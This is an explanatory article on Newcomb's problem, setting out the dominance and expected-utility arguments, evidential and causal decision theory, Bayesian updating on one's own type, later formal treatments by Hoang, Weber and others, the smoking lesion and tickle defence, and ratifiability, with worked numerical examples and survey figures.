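# Newcomb's Problem, Bayesian Updating and Updateless Decision Theory

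## What is Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. A chooser faces two boxes, and the money in one of them depends on an earlier prediction of what the chooser will do. Two principles that most people readily accept then lead to opposite choices. William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Robert Nozick, later a philosopher at Harvard, heard of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. He wrote about it in his dissertation and published a paper on it in 1969. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

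### The boxes and the predictor

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

The order of events matters. Yesterday a predictor predicted what the chooser would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. It has not touched the boxes since and will not touch them again. Today the chooser takes one box or both and keeps the contents.

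The chooser knows all of these rules and both sums, but not what the predictor expected, and so not what the opaque box contains. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) specifies that, as far as the chooser knows, the predictor has never been wrong about the chooser's own choices. The chooser also knows that it has often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to the chooser. The chooser therefore believes that the prediction is almost certainly correct. This belief is deliberately left short of certainty, because with an infallible predictor two of the four possible outcomes could never happen, and some philosophers doubt that the chooser would then have any choice to make. The predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by tossing a coin.

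| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act the chooser performs. If R is 0.9, nine in ten one-boxers find the million and nine in ten two-boxers find the opaque box empty.

### Nozick's two arguments

Under the argument from expected utility, the predictor's record means that someone who takes one box can be nearly sure of getting a million, and someone who takes both can be nearly sure of getting only a thousand. An act's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely it is given the act, so one-boxing's is much higher. This argument depends only on what the chooser should expect. Whether one-boxers' larger winnings prove them rational is a separate dispute.

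The argument from dominance supports taking both boxes, whatever the predictor's record. When the chooser decides, the opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in either case, so the chooser need not know whether the box is full. One act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the principle of dominance is that nobody should choose a dominated act. A variant in Scientific American (1974) strengthens the argument's appeal by supposing that other people can see into the opaque box from the far side. Whatever they see, the chooser will be $1,000 richer for taking both.

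Dominance reasoning, however, is safe only if the states are independent of the acts. Suppose a student reasons that he will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, that an evening out is more pleasant than an evening of revision in both cases, and that he should therefore go out. This is a bad argument because revising makes passing more likely. There is disagreement about which kind of independence is needed. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American held that the argument requires probabilistic independence, which Newcomb's problem lacks because a full box is much more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A defender of two-boxing can answer that the student's mistake was about causes. Revision helps to bring about the pass, whereas one-boxing does nothing to put the million in the box, since its contents were already settled yesterday. On this reading, causal independence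 is enough, and the dominance argument for two-boxing stands.

Nobody has found a way to settle that central point that both camps accept. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), accepts dominance and concludes that the problem is a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent maximizes expected utility conditional on the act. A one-boxer can reason in the opposite direction and treat the problem as evidence against unrestricted dominance.

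### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Some probability theory is needed to put the two positions exactly. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is true as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Bayes' rule follows from this definition. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

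Updating means replacing the old probability P(H) by P(H | E) once one has learned E.

Suppose that 1,000 people have played the game, that 300 took one box and 700 took both, and that the predictor correctly predicted 90% of each group. It filled the opaque box for 270 of the one-boxers and, by mistake, for 70 of the two-boxers, which makes 340 full boxes. An onlooker who picks a player at random and knows nothing else about her should assign probability 0.34 to her opaque box having been full. Of the 340 players with full boxes, 270 took one box, so P(one-boxing | full) is about 0.794. If the onlooker then hears that she took one box, Bayes' rule raises the probability that her box was full to 0.794 × 0.34 / 0.3, or 0.9. If the onlooker had instead heard that she took both, the probability would have fallen to 0.1, so her choice is strong evidence about the box's contents even though it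 did not affect them.

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. In symbols, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s (here, opaque box full and opaque box empty) and u(a, s) is the utility, the measure of how much the agent wants the outcome, of doing a in state s. If each dollar counts for one unit of utility, the two acts have these values:

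One-boxing: R × 1,000,000.

Two-boxing: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The extra $1,000 isn't multiplied by a probability because the two-boxer collects it whether or not the predictor erred. One-boxing has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected values are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, as long as its accuracy R exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because $1,000 is so small compared with $1,000,000; with $500,000 in the transparent box, R would have to exceed 0.75. Strictly, EDT's recommendation depends on how much the choice reveals about the contents of the opaque box. If the predictor is more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other, EDT favours one-boxing when the two accuracies add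 up to more than 1.001. A predictor that fills the opaque box for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its accuracies add up to exactly 1. The choice then carries no information about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Where the states lie beyond the agent's influence, as the contents of the opaque box do, the formula is

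U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

The only change from EDT is that the plain probability P(s) has taken the place of P(s | a). (Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a more general version in the 1970s, which weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent were to do a. It covers acts that do affect the state as well.)

If p is the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. With p = 0.34, as in the example above, the values are $340,000 and $341,000. A chooser who notices that she is about to take both boxes may well lower p to 0.1, but the values are then $100,000 and $101,000, so she still takes both. This difference does not depend on R, so although a better predictor gives her more reason to expect an empty box, it gives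 her no more reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxing would be good news. James Joyce, one of the most prominent, calls an act's value as news its auspiciousness and its value as a means its efficacy. He thinks people feel torn over Newcomb's problem because the two favor different choices, and that they should always decide what to do by efficacy. Jeffrey, in the 1960s, saw no such conflict, because a deliberating agent makes the news himself. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a study of how lay people answer the problem, describes both views.

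### Why the act and the prediction agree

If neither the act nor the earlier prediction causes the other, their frequent match needs another explanation. The usual one is a common cause, the chooser's type. This is a lasting feature, such as a disposition, a brain state or, for an artificial agent, a program, that influences both the act and the prediction.

In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, each arrow represents a direct causal influence. The agent's type has an arrow to the act and another to the prediction, since the predictor examined something that the type had shaped. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents each have an arrow to the payoff. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction or to the contents. A follower of EDT reasons from the act back to the type, and from there through the prediction to the contents of the box.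 A follower of CDT treats the act as set from outside, which amounts to deleting the arrow from the type to the act, and then considers only the act's effects.

A barometer has the same structure. Low air pressure lowers the needle and also brings storms, so a low needle is good evidence of bad weather, but pushing the needle up will not prevent the rain. To a two-boxer, leaving the thousand on the table in the hope of a million is like pushing the needle. A one-boxer will object that the chooser, unlike someone pushing the needle, does not act from outside the system, because the chooser's type produces the choice, just as it did for all the earlier players.

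The disagreement can disappear if the graph is different. If a hidden trapdoor emptied the opaque box whenever the chooser reached for both, or if choices could affect the past, an arrow would run from the act to the contents, and followers of both theories would take one box. It is unclear how often the disputed kind of graph occurs in ordinary life. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas, where each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

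### Acts, policies and decision procedures

People who argue about Newcomb's problem are not always judging the same thing, and some of the heat comes from that.

Newcomb's problem can be read as a question about an act. Once the prediction has been made and the boxes are on the table, is it better to take one box or both? The arguments from expected utility and dominance are both about this question.

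One may instead be judging a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the standard problem, the chooser sees the same thing whether the opaque box is full or empty, so a policy specifies only one act and looks just like an act. If the chooser could look inside before choosing, a policy would assign one act to seeing a full box and one to seeing an empty box, giving four possible policies. One can also evaluate policies before the prediction, when the agent's policy may still affect what the predictor does. The act that looks best at the time of choice may not belong to the policy that looks best before the prediction.

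A decision procedure, such as EDT or CDT, is a method for picking acts or policies in any problem. Success in Newcomb's problem is at most one reason to favour it, because a procedure that does well there may do badly in other problems.

One can give different answers about which type of person it is better to be and which act to choose. In a dialogue by Joyce, the causal decision theorist concedes that it would have been better for her to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this gives her any reason to one-box once she faces the choice. One-boxers tend to find this unsatisfying, and some have built procedures that choose a policy first and derive the act from it. But Joyce's position is consistent, because the claim that it pays to be the kind of person who one-boxes is different from the claim that one-boxing pays.

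### How people answer

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Philosophers are still divided. In the latest large survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked academic philosophers a hundred questions in October and November 2020, and they report the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). On Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.2% gave some other answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that these shares exclude 714 of the 1,785 respondents (40%), who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

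Philosophers' overall split on Newcomb's problem barely changed between Bourget and Chalmers's surveys in 2009 and 2020. Among comparable departments, with skipped answers included in the total, support for two-boxing went from 31.4% to 31.2% and support for one-boxing from 21.3% to 20.1%. Decision theorists favour two-boxing more than other philosophers do. That may be because studying decision theory leads people to two-boxing, or because people with causal intuitions are drawn to the subject, and we can't tell which from the survey.

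In early surveys and experiments outside philosophy, large majorities chose one box. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in his magazine column, 652 readers sent in their answers, and 483 of them, about 74%, would take one box. These readers were self-selected and had first read an argument for each side. In a small 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the predictor with a computer program that used a database of earlier choices, so that participants wouldn't think their choice could affect the past. A smaller majority, 65% of 40 participants, took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which collects these figures, adds two new studies. A majority took one box in the first study, but a majority took both in the second, which did more to rule out backward causation.

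If that pattern holds up, many lay one-boxers were not siding with EDT against CDT. They thought their choice would put the money in the box, and on that assumption CDT also recommends one-boxing. The lay two-boxers are awkward for defenders of CDT, because they did not distinguish what they would choose from what they would be glad to learn they had chosen, and Joyce's case for CDT rests on that distinction.

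## How can evidence about your own type favour taking one box?

EDT favours one-boxing because the opaque box is more likely to be full when the player takes only that box. So far, that difference in probability has come from the predictor's record. A Bayesian argument derives it from something more basic, the player's uncertainty about her own type. Her act is evidence about her type, and the predictor examined that type before deciding whether to fill the box. Taking one box is therefore evidence that the predictor saw a one-boxer.

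### A model with two types

Suppose that there are only two types of player. The one-boxing type usually takes one box and the two-boxing type usually takes both, but people of either type sometimes act out of character. Three numbers complete the model:

- Before she acts, the player gives probability 0.5 to being the one-boxing type.
- A player's act fits her type 90% of the time.
- The predictor reads a player's type correctly 95% of the time, and it fills the opaque box when it reads the one-boxing type.

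The model also assumes that, among players of the same type, the predictor reads those who act out of character as accurately as the rest. Type is then the only link between a player's choice and the contents of the opaque box.

The player can now update on her own act. Half of all players take one box (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so Bayes' rule gives

P(one-boxing type | one-boxing) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.

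If she is the one-boxing type, her box is full with probability 0.95. If she is the two-boxing type and has merely acted out of character, it is full only if the predictor misread her, which has probability 0.05. Together these give

P(full | one-boxing) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The same steps for a player who takes both boxes give

P(full | two-boxing) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

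Before acting, she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing raises her probability that it is full to 0.86 and two-boxing lowers it to 0.14, so her expected payoff is $860,000 if she one-boxes and $141,000 if she two-boxes.

The predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.86 here, below both 0.9 and 0.95, because a prediction can fail if the predictor misreads the player's type or if the player acts against that type. If both happen, the errors cancel. With an even prior, the probability of a full box is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by (2 × 0.9 − 1) × (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 0.72. This gap is zero if either the player's acts or the predictor's readings match types only by chance. But if both match types just 55% of the time, the gap is 0.01, and one-boxing still has the higher expected sum, $505,000 against $496,000.

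How much a player learns from her choice also depends on her prior. If she assigns a probability of only 0.2 to being the one-boxing type, taking one box raises that to about 0.69 and the probability of a full box to about 0.67. If she takes both boxes, the probability of a full box is about 0.07. Under EDT she should still take one box, but her choice now changes the probability of a full box less, and a player who is already certain of her type learns nothing from her choice.

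The condition for one-boxing has the same form however the correlation arises. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes Newcomb's problem with equations in which background factors such as age, sex and education influence both the act and the prediction. These equations yield EDT's requirement that the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. He states the requirement as a margin by which a prediction of two-boxing must be more probable given two-boxing than given one-boxing. With the usual sums, the margin must exceed 0.001, and in the two-type example it is 0.72.

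### From other players' boxes to your own

The numbers in the model could come from records of earlier players, but the player needs probabilities for herself, given everything she knows. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) states as a condition of the problem that nothing the player knows, including private facts about herself and the progress of her thinking, may change how likely she thinks a correct prediction is, given her act.

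His example is a predictor who sorts people into categories and predicts whatever most people in the category do. Suppose a new graduate student in philosophy knows that the predictor asked only about her studies, so she knows which category she is in. She has not heard what other philosophy students think of the problem, and does not know what they choose. If she regards herself as typical, her own choice is a sample of one from the group, and so is evidence about what most philosophy students choose and what the predictor expected.

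Suppose the player used to be a military intelligence officer. The predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former officers, so she may doubt that the general figure applies to her. Neal observes that such doubts are easier to sustain when accuracy is modest. A player can believe she is an exception to a 90% record, but hardly to a 99.99% one. He still argues that a moderately accurate predictor can meet his condition, and that the player should then take both boxes. He thus accepts that her choice is evidence about the box but denies that she should choose on that basis.

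### A predictor with more data

The two-type model treats the predictor's skill as a number. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, instead asks how much the predictor knows about the player that the player does not know herself. He divides the player into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which produces the act. The epistemic system can be unsure what the decision system will do, even a moment before the act.

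An outsider may know more about how you make decisions than you do. Large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions, and a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to many students over the years may predict a new student's answer better than the student can.

Hoang's predictor applies Bayes' rule to its data to get a credence, or degree of belief, c that the player will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability c, and fills the opaque box if the coin lands heads. Neal mentions a similar rule that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, published in 2013. Aaronson's player may choose at random, and if the predictor expects her to take one box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. EDT recommends that she take one box with probability 1 and CDT recommends probability 0, so the two theories still conflict.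 Hoang's rule differs in that c can lie between 0 and 1 just because the predictor is unsure, even if the player never chooses at random.

The result requires the player to believe that the predictor started from the same prior as she did and has all her data, and possibly more. She must also give each act a nonzero probability, since one cannot condition on an act of probability zero.

Let p be the player's own credence that she will take one box. If she learned c, she would adopt it as her credence, because c is based on everything she knows and perhaps more. So P(one-boxing | c) = c. Since she does not know c, p must equal the average of the values she thinks c might have, weighted by their probabilities. By the coin rule, P(full | c) is also c, so before she acts, p is also her probability that the box is full.

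For any given c, the coin toss and the act are independent, which makes the probability of one-boxing and finding the box full c × c. Averaged over the possible values of c, this is p² + σ². Here σ² is the variance of c as the player expects it, that is, the average squared distance of c from p. Dividing by p, the probability of one-boxing, gives

P(full | one-boxing) = p + σ²/p.

For two-boxing with a full box the average is that of c × (1 − c), or p − p² − σ². Dividing by 1 − p gives

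P(full | two-boxing) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

One-boxing has the higher expected sum if the difference between these two probabilities, multiplied by $1,000,000, is more than the $1,000 in the transparent box. The difference is σ²/p + σ²/(1 − p), which simplifies to σ²/(p(1 − p)). The condition is therefore

σ² > 0.001 × p(1 − p).

This matches Hoang's Theorem 2, which uses the ratio of the two sums in place of 0.001 and favours one-boxing in a tie. It is also Sjölander's condition, with the margin expressed in terms of the predictor's knowledge.

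If one-boxing counts as 1 and two-boxing as 0, the variance of the act is p(1 − p), which measures how unsure the player is about what she will do. The ratio σ²/(p(1 − p)) is the share of that uncertainty she expects the predictor's extra data to remove, and a share of one in a thousand is enough to favour one-boxing. The table is for a player with p = 0.5 who thinks c has two equally likely possible values, except in the top row, where only one value is possible.

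| Possible values of c | σ² | Probability of a full box, one-boxing | Probability of a full box, two-boxing | Expected sum, one-boxing | Expected sum, two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | $500,800 | $500,200 |
| 0.14 or 0.86 | 0.1296 | 0.7592 | 0.2408 | $759,200 | $241,800 |
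| 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The advice changes between the second row and the third. The fourth row shows the predictor from the two-type model, which has a credence of 0.86 or 0.14 after reading the player. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.72 to about 0.52 because the predictor now tosses a coin instead of acting on its reading.

### Why equal knowledge gives no reason to one-box

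If the predictor has the player's prior and exactly her data, it must reach the same credence as she does. She then knows that c equals p, and σ² is zero. Both conditional probabilities reduce to p, so the box is equally likely to be full whether she takes one box or both, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Hoang states this as a corollary that holds for any two sums. The player already knows the bias of the coin, so her act gives her no evidence about how it landed.

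A predictor of this kind can still have an impressive record. Suppose the player is 99% sure she will take one box, and the predictor, who knows only what she knows, is also 99% sure. The box is full with probability 0.99, and its contents will match her choice about 98% of the time. But nearly all of those successes occur when she takes one box. If she takes both, the box is still full with probability 0.99, so the accuracy is 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. These add up to 1, as they do for a predictor that fills the box for everybody.

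At the other extreme, the predictor is almost never in doubt. Hoang proves that for any fixed uncertainty the player has about her own act, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation if the predictor is sufficiently well informed. The predictor's remaining doubt has to be small compared with hers. If she is 99% sure of one-boxing and expects c to be either 0.999 or 0.001, then two-boxing would still leave about a 10% chance of a full box, because taking both boxes would be so surprising that a mistake by the predictor becomes a serious possibility.

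Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data never reduces σ² and usually increases it, provided the predictor's data include all of the player's. He expects the same pattern when each has information the other lacks, but leaves the proof open. If the player has all of the predictor's data, she knows c and should take both boxes, provided she regards the coin toss as independent of her choice.

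A defender of CDT can accept all of Hoang's algebra. He compares acts by the expected reward conditional on each and deliberately leaves out a separate notion of cause, so his theorem shows when EDT recommends one-boxing but gives no independent reason to follow EDT. For each possible value of c, the player gets $1,000 more on average by taking both boxes. One-boxing does better only when she averages over the values of c, which she cannot see, using weights that depend on her act.

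### A problem in which the agent expects to choose badly

Hoang also proves that no agent can be sure of choosing the act with the highest conditional expectation in every problem. For any number n of options, there is a problem in which an agent who is uncertain of its own choice must give probability at least 1 − 1/n to making what it considers a bad choice.

The proof constructs such a problem. There are n opaque boxes, and the agent may take one. A predictor has the agent's prior and data, so it can calculate the probability the agent assigns to taking each box. It puts a prize in the first box whose probability is 1/n or less, which must exist because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent knows this rule and can do the same calculation, so it knows where the prize is, yet it assigns a probability of at most 1/n to taking that box.

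Suppose there are two boxes and the agent is 70% sure it will take the left one. The prize is then in the right one. The agent can work this out and still expect, with probability 0.7, to take the left one. Switching to the right box wouldn't help if the agent had expected to switch, because its credence in taking the right box would then have been high and the predictor would have put the prize in the left one. With ten boxes, the agent must be at least 90% sure of making a bad choice.

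Hoang concludes that a procedure may often pick the act with the highest conditional expectation, but cannot be guaranteed to do so in every problem. That is a difficulty for EDT as a complete procedure, but it doesn't favour either answer to Newcomb's problem. Hoang's predictor places the prize according to the agent's credences and works against whatever the agent is most confident of doing, whereas Newcomb's predictor tries to match the act. The result doesn't hold if rewards cannot depend on how unsure an agent is about its own decision. Marcus Hutter built that restriction into AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

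### Conditioning on a correct prediction

You can also reach the one-boxing answer without types or any account of how the predictor works. In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) write Newcomb's problem as a short probabilistic program, which draws values at random and discards those that conflict with a stated condition. In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing.

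The program draws a prediction and a choice independently, each with even odds, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. An "observe" instruction then discards the two combinations in which the prediction and the choice differ. This leaves a one-boxer with $10 and a two-boxer with $1, so the program returns those amounts when conditioned on the corresponding choice.

For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, the program keeps each matching combination with probability 4/5 and each mismatched one with probability 1/5, which leaves weights of 1/5 for each match and 1/20 for each mismatch. Given two-boxing, the payoff is $11 with probability 1/5 and $1 with probability 4/5, for an average of $3. One-boxing pays $10 with probability 4/5, for an average of $8. EDT's formula gives the same values when R is 0.8.

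The program reaches them differently from the two-type model. In that model, the act and the box are correlated because the player's type influenced both. In the program, they start out independent and become correlated because the program discards most of the cases in which they disagree. The case for one-boxing depends entirely on the observe instruction, because without it the opaque box is full half the time whatever the player does, and two-boxing averages $6 against $5 for one-boxing.

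Di Lavore and colleagues use the same instruction for the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat and the player must decide whether to switch. There the instruction records something the player has seen, whereas in Newcomb's problem it represents the player's confidence that the prediction will prove correct, which nobody has yet observed. A two-boxer can share that confidence and still object to using it this way, because doing so makes the probability of a full box depend on an act that has no effect on the box. Di Lavore and colleagues say it is generally accepted that a formalisation that ignores the correlation gives the wrong answer. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey of philosophers, in which two-boxing was the more popular answer.

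### A game about who moves first

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, traces the disagreement to a belief about timing. He treats the problem as a game between the player and a predictor that wants to be right. The predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the player then chooses without seeing which. The predictor may then see her choice and change the contents to match it. Let m be the probability the player assigns to this last step.

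Weber solves the game backwards. If the predictor gets to revise the box, it will put the million in for a one-boxer and leave nothing for a two-boxer, since otherwise its prediction would be wrong. The player knows this. If the predictor can't revise the box, she gets whatever it first put there, whichever act she chooses, so that amount doesn't affect the comparison. If m is the probability that the predictor gets to revise the box, one-boxing gains her m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing gains her $1,000, so she should take one box if m is at least 0.001.

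Suppose that m is 0.01. If the box is full at first, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. If it is empty at first, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. One-boxing is $9,000 better in both cases, even though the player thinks there is a 99% chance that the contents are already final.

The predictor also knows m in Weber's game, so it can foresee the player's choice and fill the box correctly at the start. It is always right, whether the player has a high m and receives the million or a low m and receives $1,000. A perfect record is therefore compatible with either choice, and the player cannot infer m from it. This holds for a player who values each additional dollar equally or is averse to risk. But a risk-seeking player whose m falls in a certain middle range will take both boxes if the opaque box starts full and only one if it starts empty,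 so the predictor's first filling will be wrong either way.

Weber presents this as a resolution, but his player's reason for one-boxing has nothing to do with her type. She thinks her choice may cause the predictor to put in the money, so CDT gives her the same advice. In his other reading, the predictor never revises anything but is one of two kinds, one that moves after seeing the act and one that moves before it. The reason for one-boxing is still causal. Under the standard rules the predictor has finished before the player chooses, which makes m zero, and Weber's player then takes both boxes however good the predictor's record is. His result does show that slight doubt about those rules can change the answer. With the usual sums, lay one-boxers needed only a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that their choice could affect the box.

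## Does the argument survive if you already know your type?

The argument from types depends on the player being unsure of her type. If she is certain she is the one-boxing type, the two-type model gives a probability of 0.95 that the opaque box is full, whichever act she chooses. Her act is linked to the box only through her type, so taking both boxes would show only that she had acted out of character. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000. If she is certain she is the two-boxing type, the values are $50,000 and $51,000. In both cases EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

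Her type screens off her act from the contents of the box. A fact screens off an act from a state if, for someone who knows the fact, the act gives no further evidence about the state. Here,

P(full | act and type) = P(full | type).

Similarly, someone who has already measured the air pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from the barometer.

### How sure do you have to be?

The argument may survive even if the player is nearly certain of her type. The table shows what happens in the two-type model as she becomes more confident that she is the one-boxing type. The fourth column shows how much one-boxing raises the expected contents of the opaque box, and the last column subtracts the $1,000 she gives up.

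| Prior for the one-boxing type | Probability of a full box, one-boxing | Probability of a full box, two-boxing | Gain in expected contents | Net advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | $720,000 | $719,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9490 | 0.8750 | about $74,000 | about $73,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.9499 | 0.9420 | about $7,900 | about $6,900 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9500 | 0.9492 | about $800 | about −$200 |
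| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $0 | −$1,000 |

If a player is 99.9% sure she is the one-boxing type, taking both boxes would lower that probability to about 99.1%. With $1 million at stake, even this small drop outweighs the extra $1,000. She should take both boxes only once her doubt about her type falls to roughly one in 8,000, and by symmetry the same is true of a player who is nearly sure she is the two-boxing type. This threshold depends on the amounts in the boxes. With $100,000 in the transparent box, a player who was 99% sure of her type should take both.

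The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who can set aside the evidence from her choice once she has a probability for the common cause. In the two-type model, she can do this only if she knows, or very nearly knows, her type, since a player with a probability of 0.5 for each type can still learn a lot from her choice.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

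Some evidentialists welcome this result, because EDT's usual advice looks foolish in other problems with the same structure. In the standard example, the smoking lesion, a gene (in some versions, a brain lesion) causes lung cancer and makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is a sign of the gene.

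An evidentialist can resist that conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 80% of carriers crave cigarettes, against 20% of everyone else. The gene affects smoking only through the craving, and 90% of people with the craving smoke, against 10% of those without it. Of the carriers, 60% get cancer, against 10% of the rest. A smoker then has a 47% chance of cancer and a non-smoker a 23% chance, which looks like a strong reason to abstain. But suppose a woman deciding whether to smoke notices that she has the craving. She now has an 80% chance of carrying the gene and a 50% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, so EDT permits her to smoke.

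Philosophers call a felt sign of this kind a tickle, after a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player's left little finger tickles just when the million is in the box. Most players have no such luck. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that does the same job. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning. A common cause can influence a rational agent's act only by influencing her beliefs and desires, because those are what she chooses from. Let T, the "metatickle", be a full description of them, let C be the common cause and let A be the act. Then

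P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

If she knows T, the cause makes no difference to how likely she is to perform the act. Independence runs in both directions, so the act makes no difference to how likely the cause is. And if the act is connected with the state S only through C, it gives no evidence about S either:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

In Newcomb's problem, S is a full box and C is whatever the predictor detected. A player who knows her own beliefs and desires should then take both boxes, even if she follows EDT.

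The cause might instead change the rule the agent uses to decide, which a list of her beliefs and desires would not reveal. Eells thought a rational agent could dismiss this possibility, since she would believe that her training and the other sources of her rationality had a far stronger influence on how she decides. Paul Horwich was less confident, because he thought an agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. If she doubts that she maximizes expected utility, she can still learn something about herself from her choice that the predictor already knew.

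Introspection can also be too coarse. A commenter in the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion* imagines that the lesion produces a desire strong enough to make a person smoke, and that everyone with a desire of that strength does smoke. You can feel some desire for a cigarette (the tickle), but you can't tell whether it is strong enough until you see whether you light one. The act is then your only evidence about the lesion. Much of the disagreement over what EDT recommends in this problem comes from not specifying what the agent can learn by introspection. A participant in *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that some versions let the agent check whether she enjoys smoking and others do not.

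David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows herself. He objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational people, whose choices may have other influences or who may not know how strong their desires are. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies that every normative theory has this problem, including CDT, which requires the agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships even though she may be unable to. He argues that a fair comparison should use the best version of each theory. This is a reasonable answer if the question is which theory suits an ideal agent, but it gives little help to an ordinary player who has looked inward and is still unsure of her type.

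### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey reached two-boxing in a way that didn't need a common cause. He proposed that an agent should judge an act by the beliefs she would have after deciding on it. A decision is ratifiable if, given those beliefs, the chosen act still looks at least as good as every alternative.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Write U(b | a) for the expected utility of doing b, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do a:

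U(b | a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(b, s).

An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative b. Suppose the predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.9. A player who has decided on one box assigns probability 0.9 to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 to her and switching to both boxes is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, she assigns probability 0.1 to the opaque box being full. Two-boxing is then worth $101,000 and switching to one box is worth $100,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable act.

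The definition gets this result by holding the contents of the box fixed while comparing the two acts, as CDT does. Skyrms points out that the agent needs causal judgment to apply it, because she must first identify the states that her acts do not influence. Once she has identified them, she can choose an act more simply by calculating with their unconditional probabilities. Ratifiability therefore gives evidentialists the two-boxing answer only by relying on the causal notions that many of them hoped to avoid.

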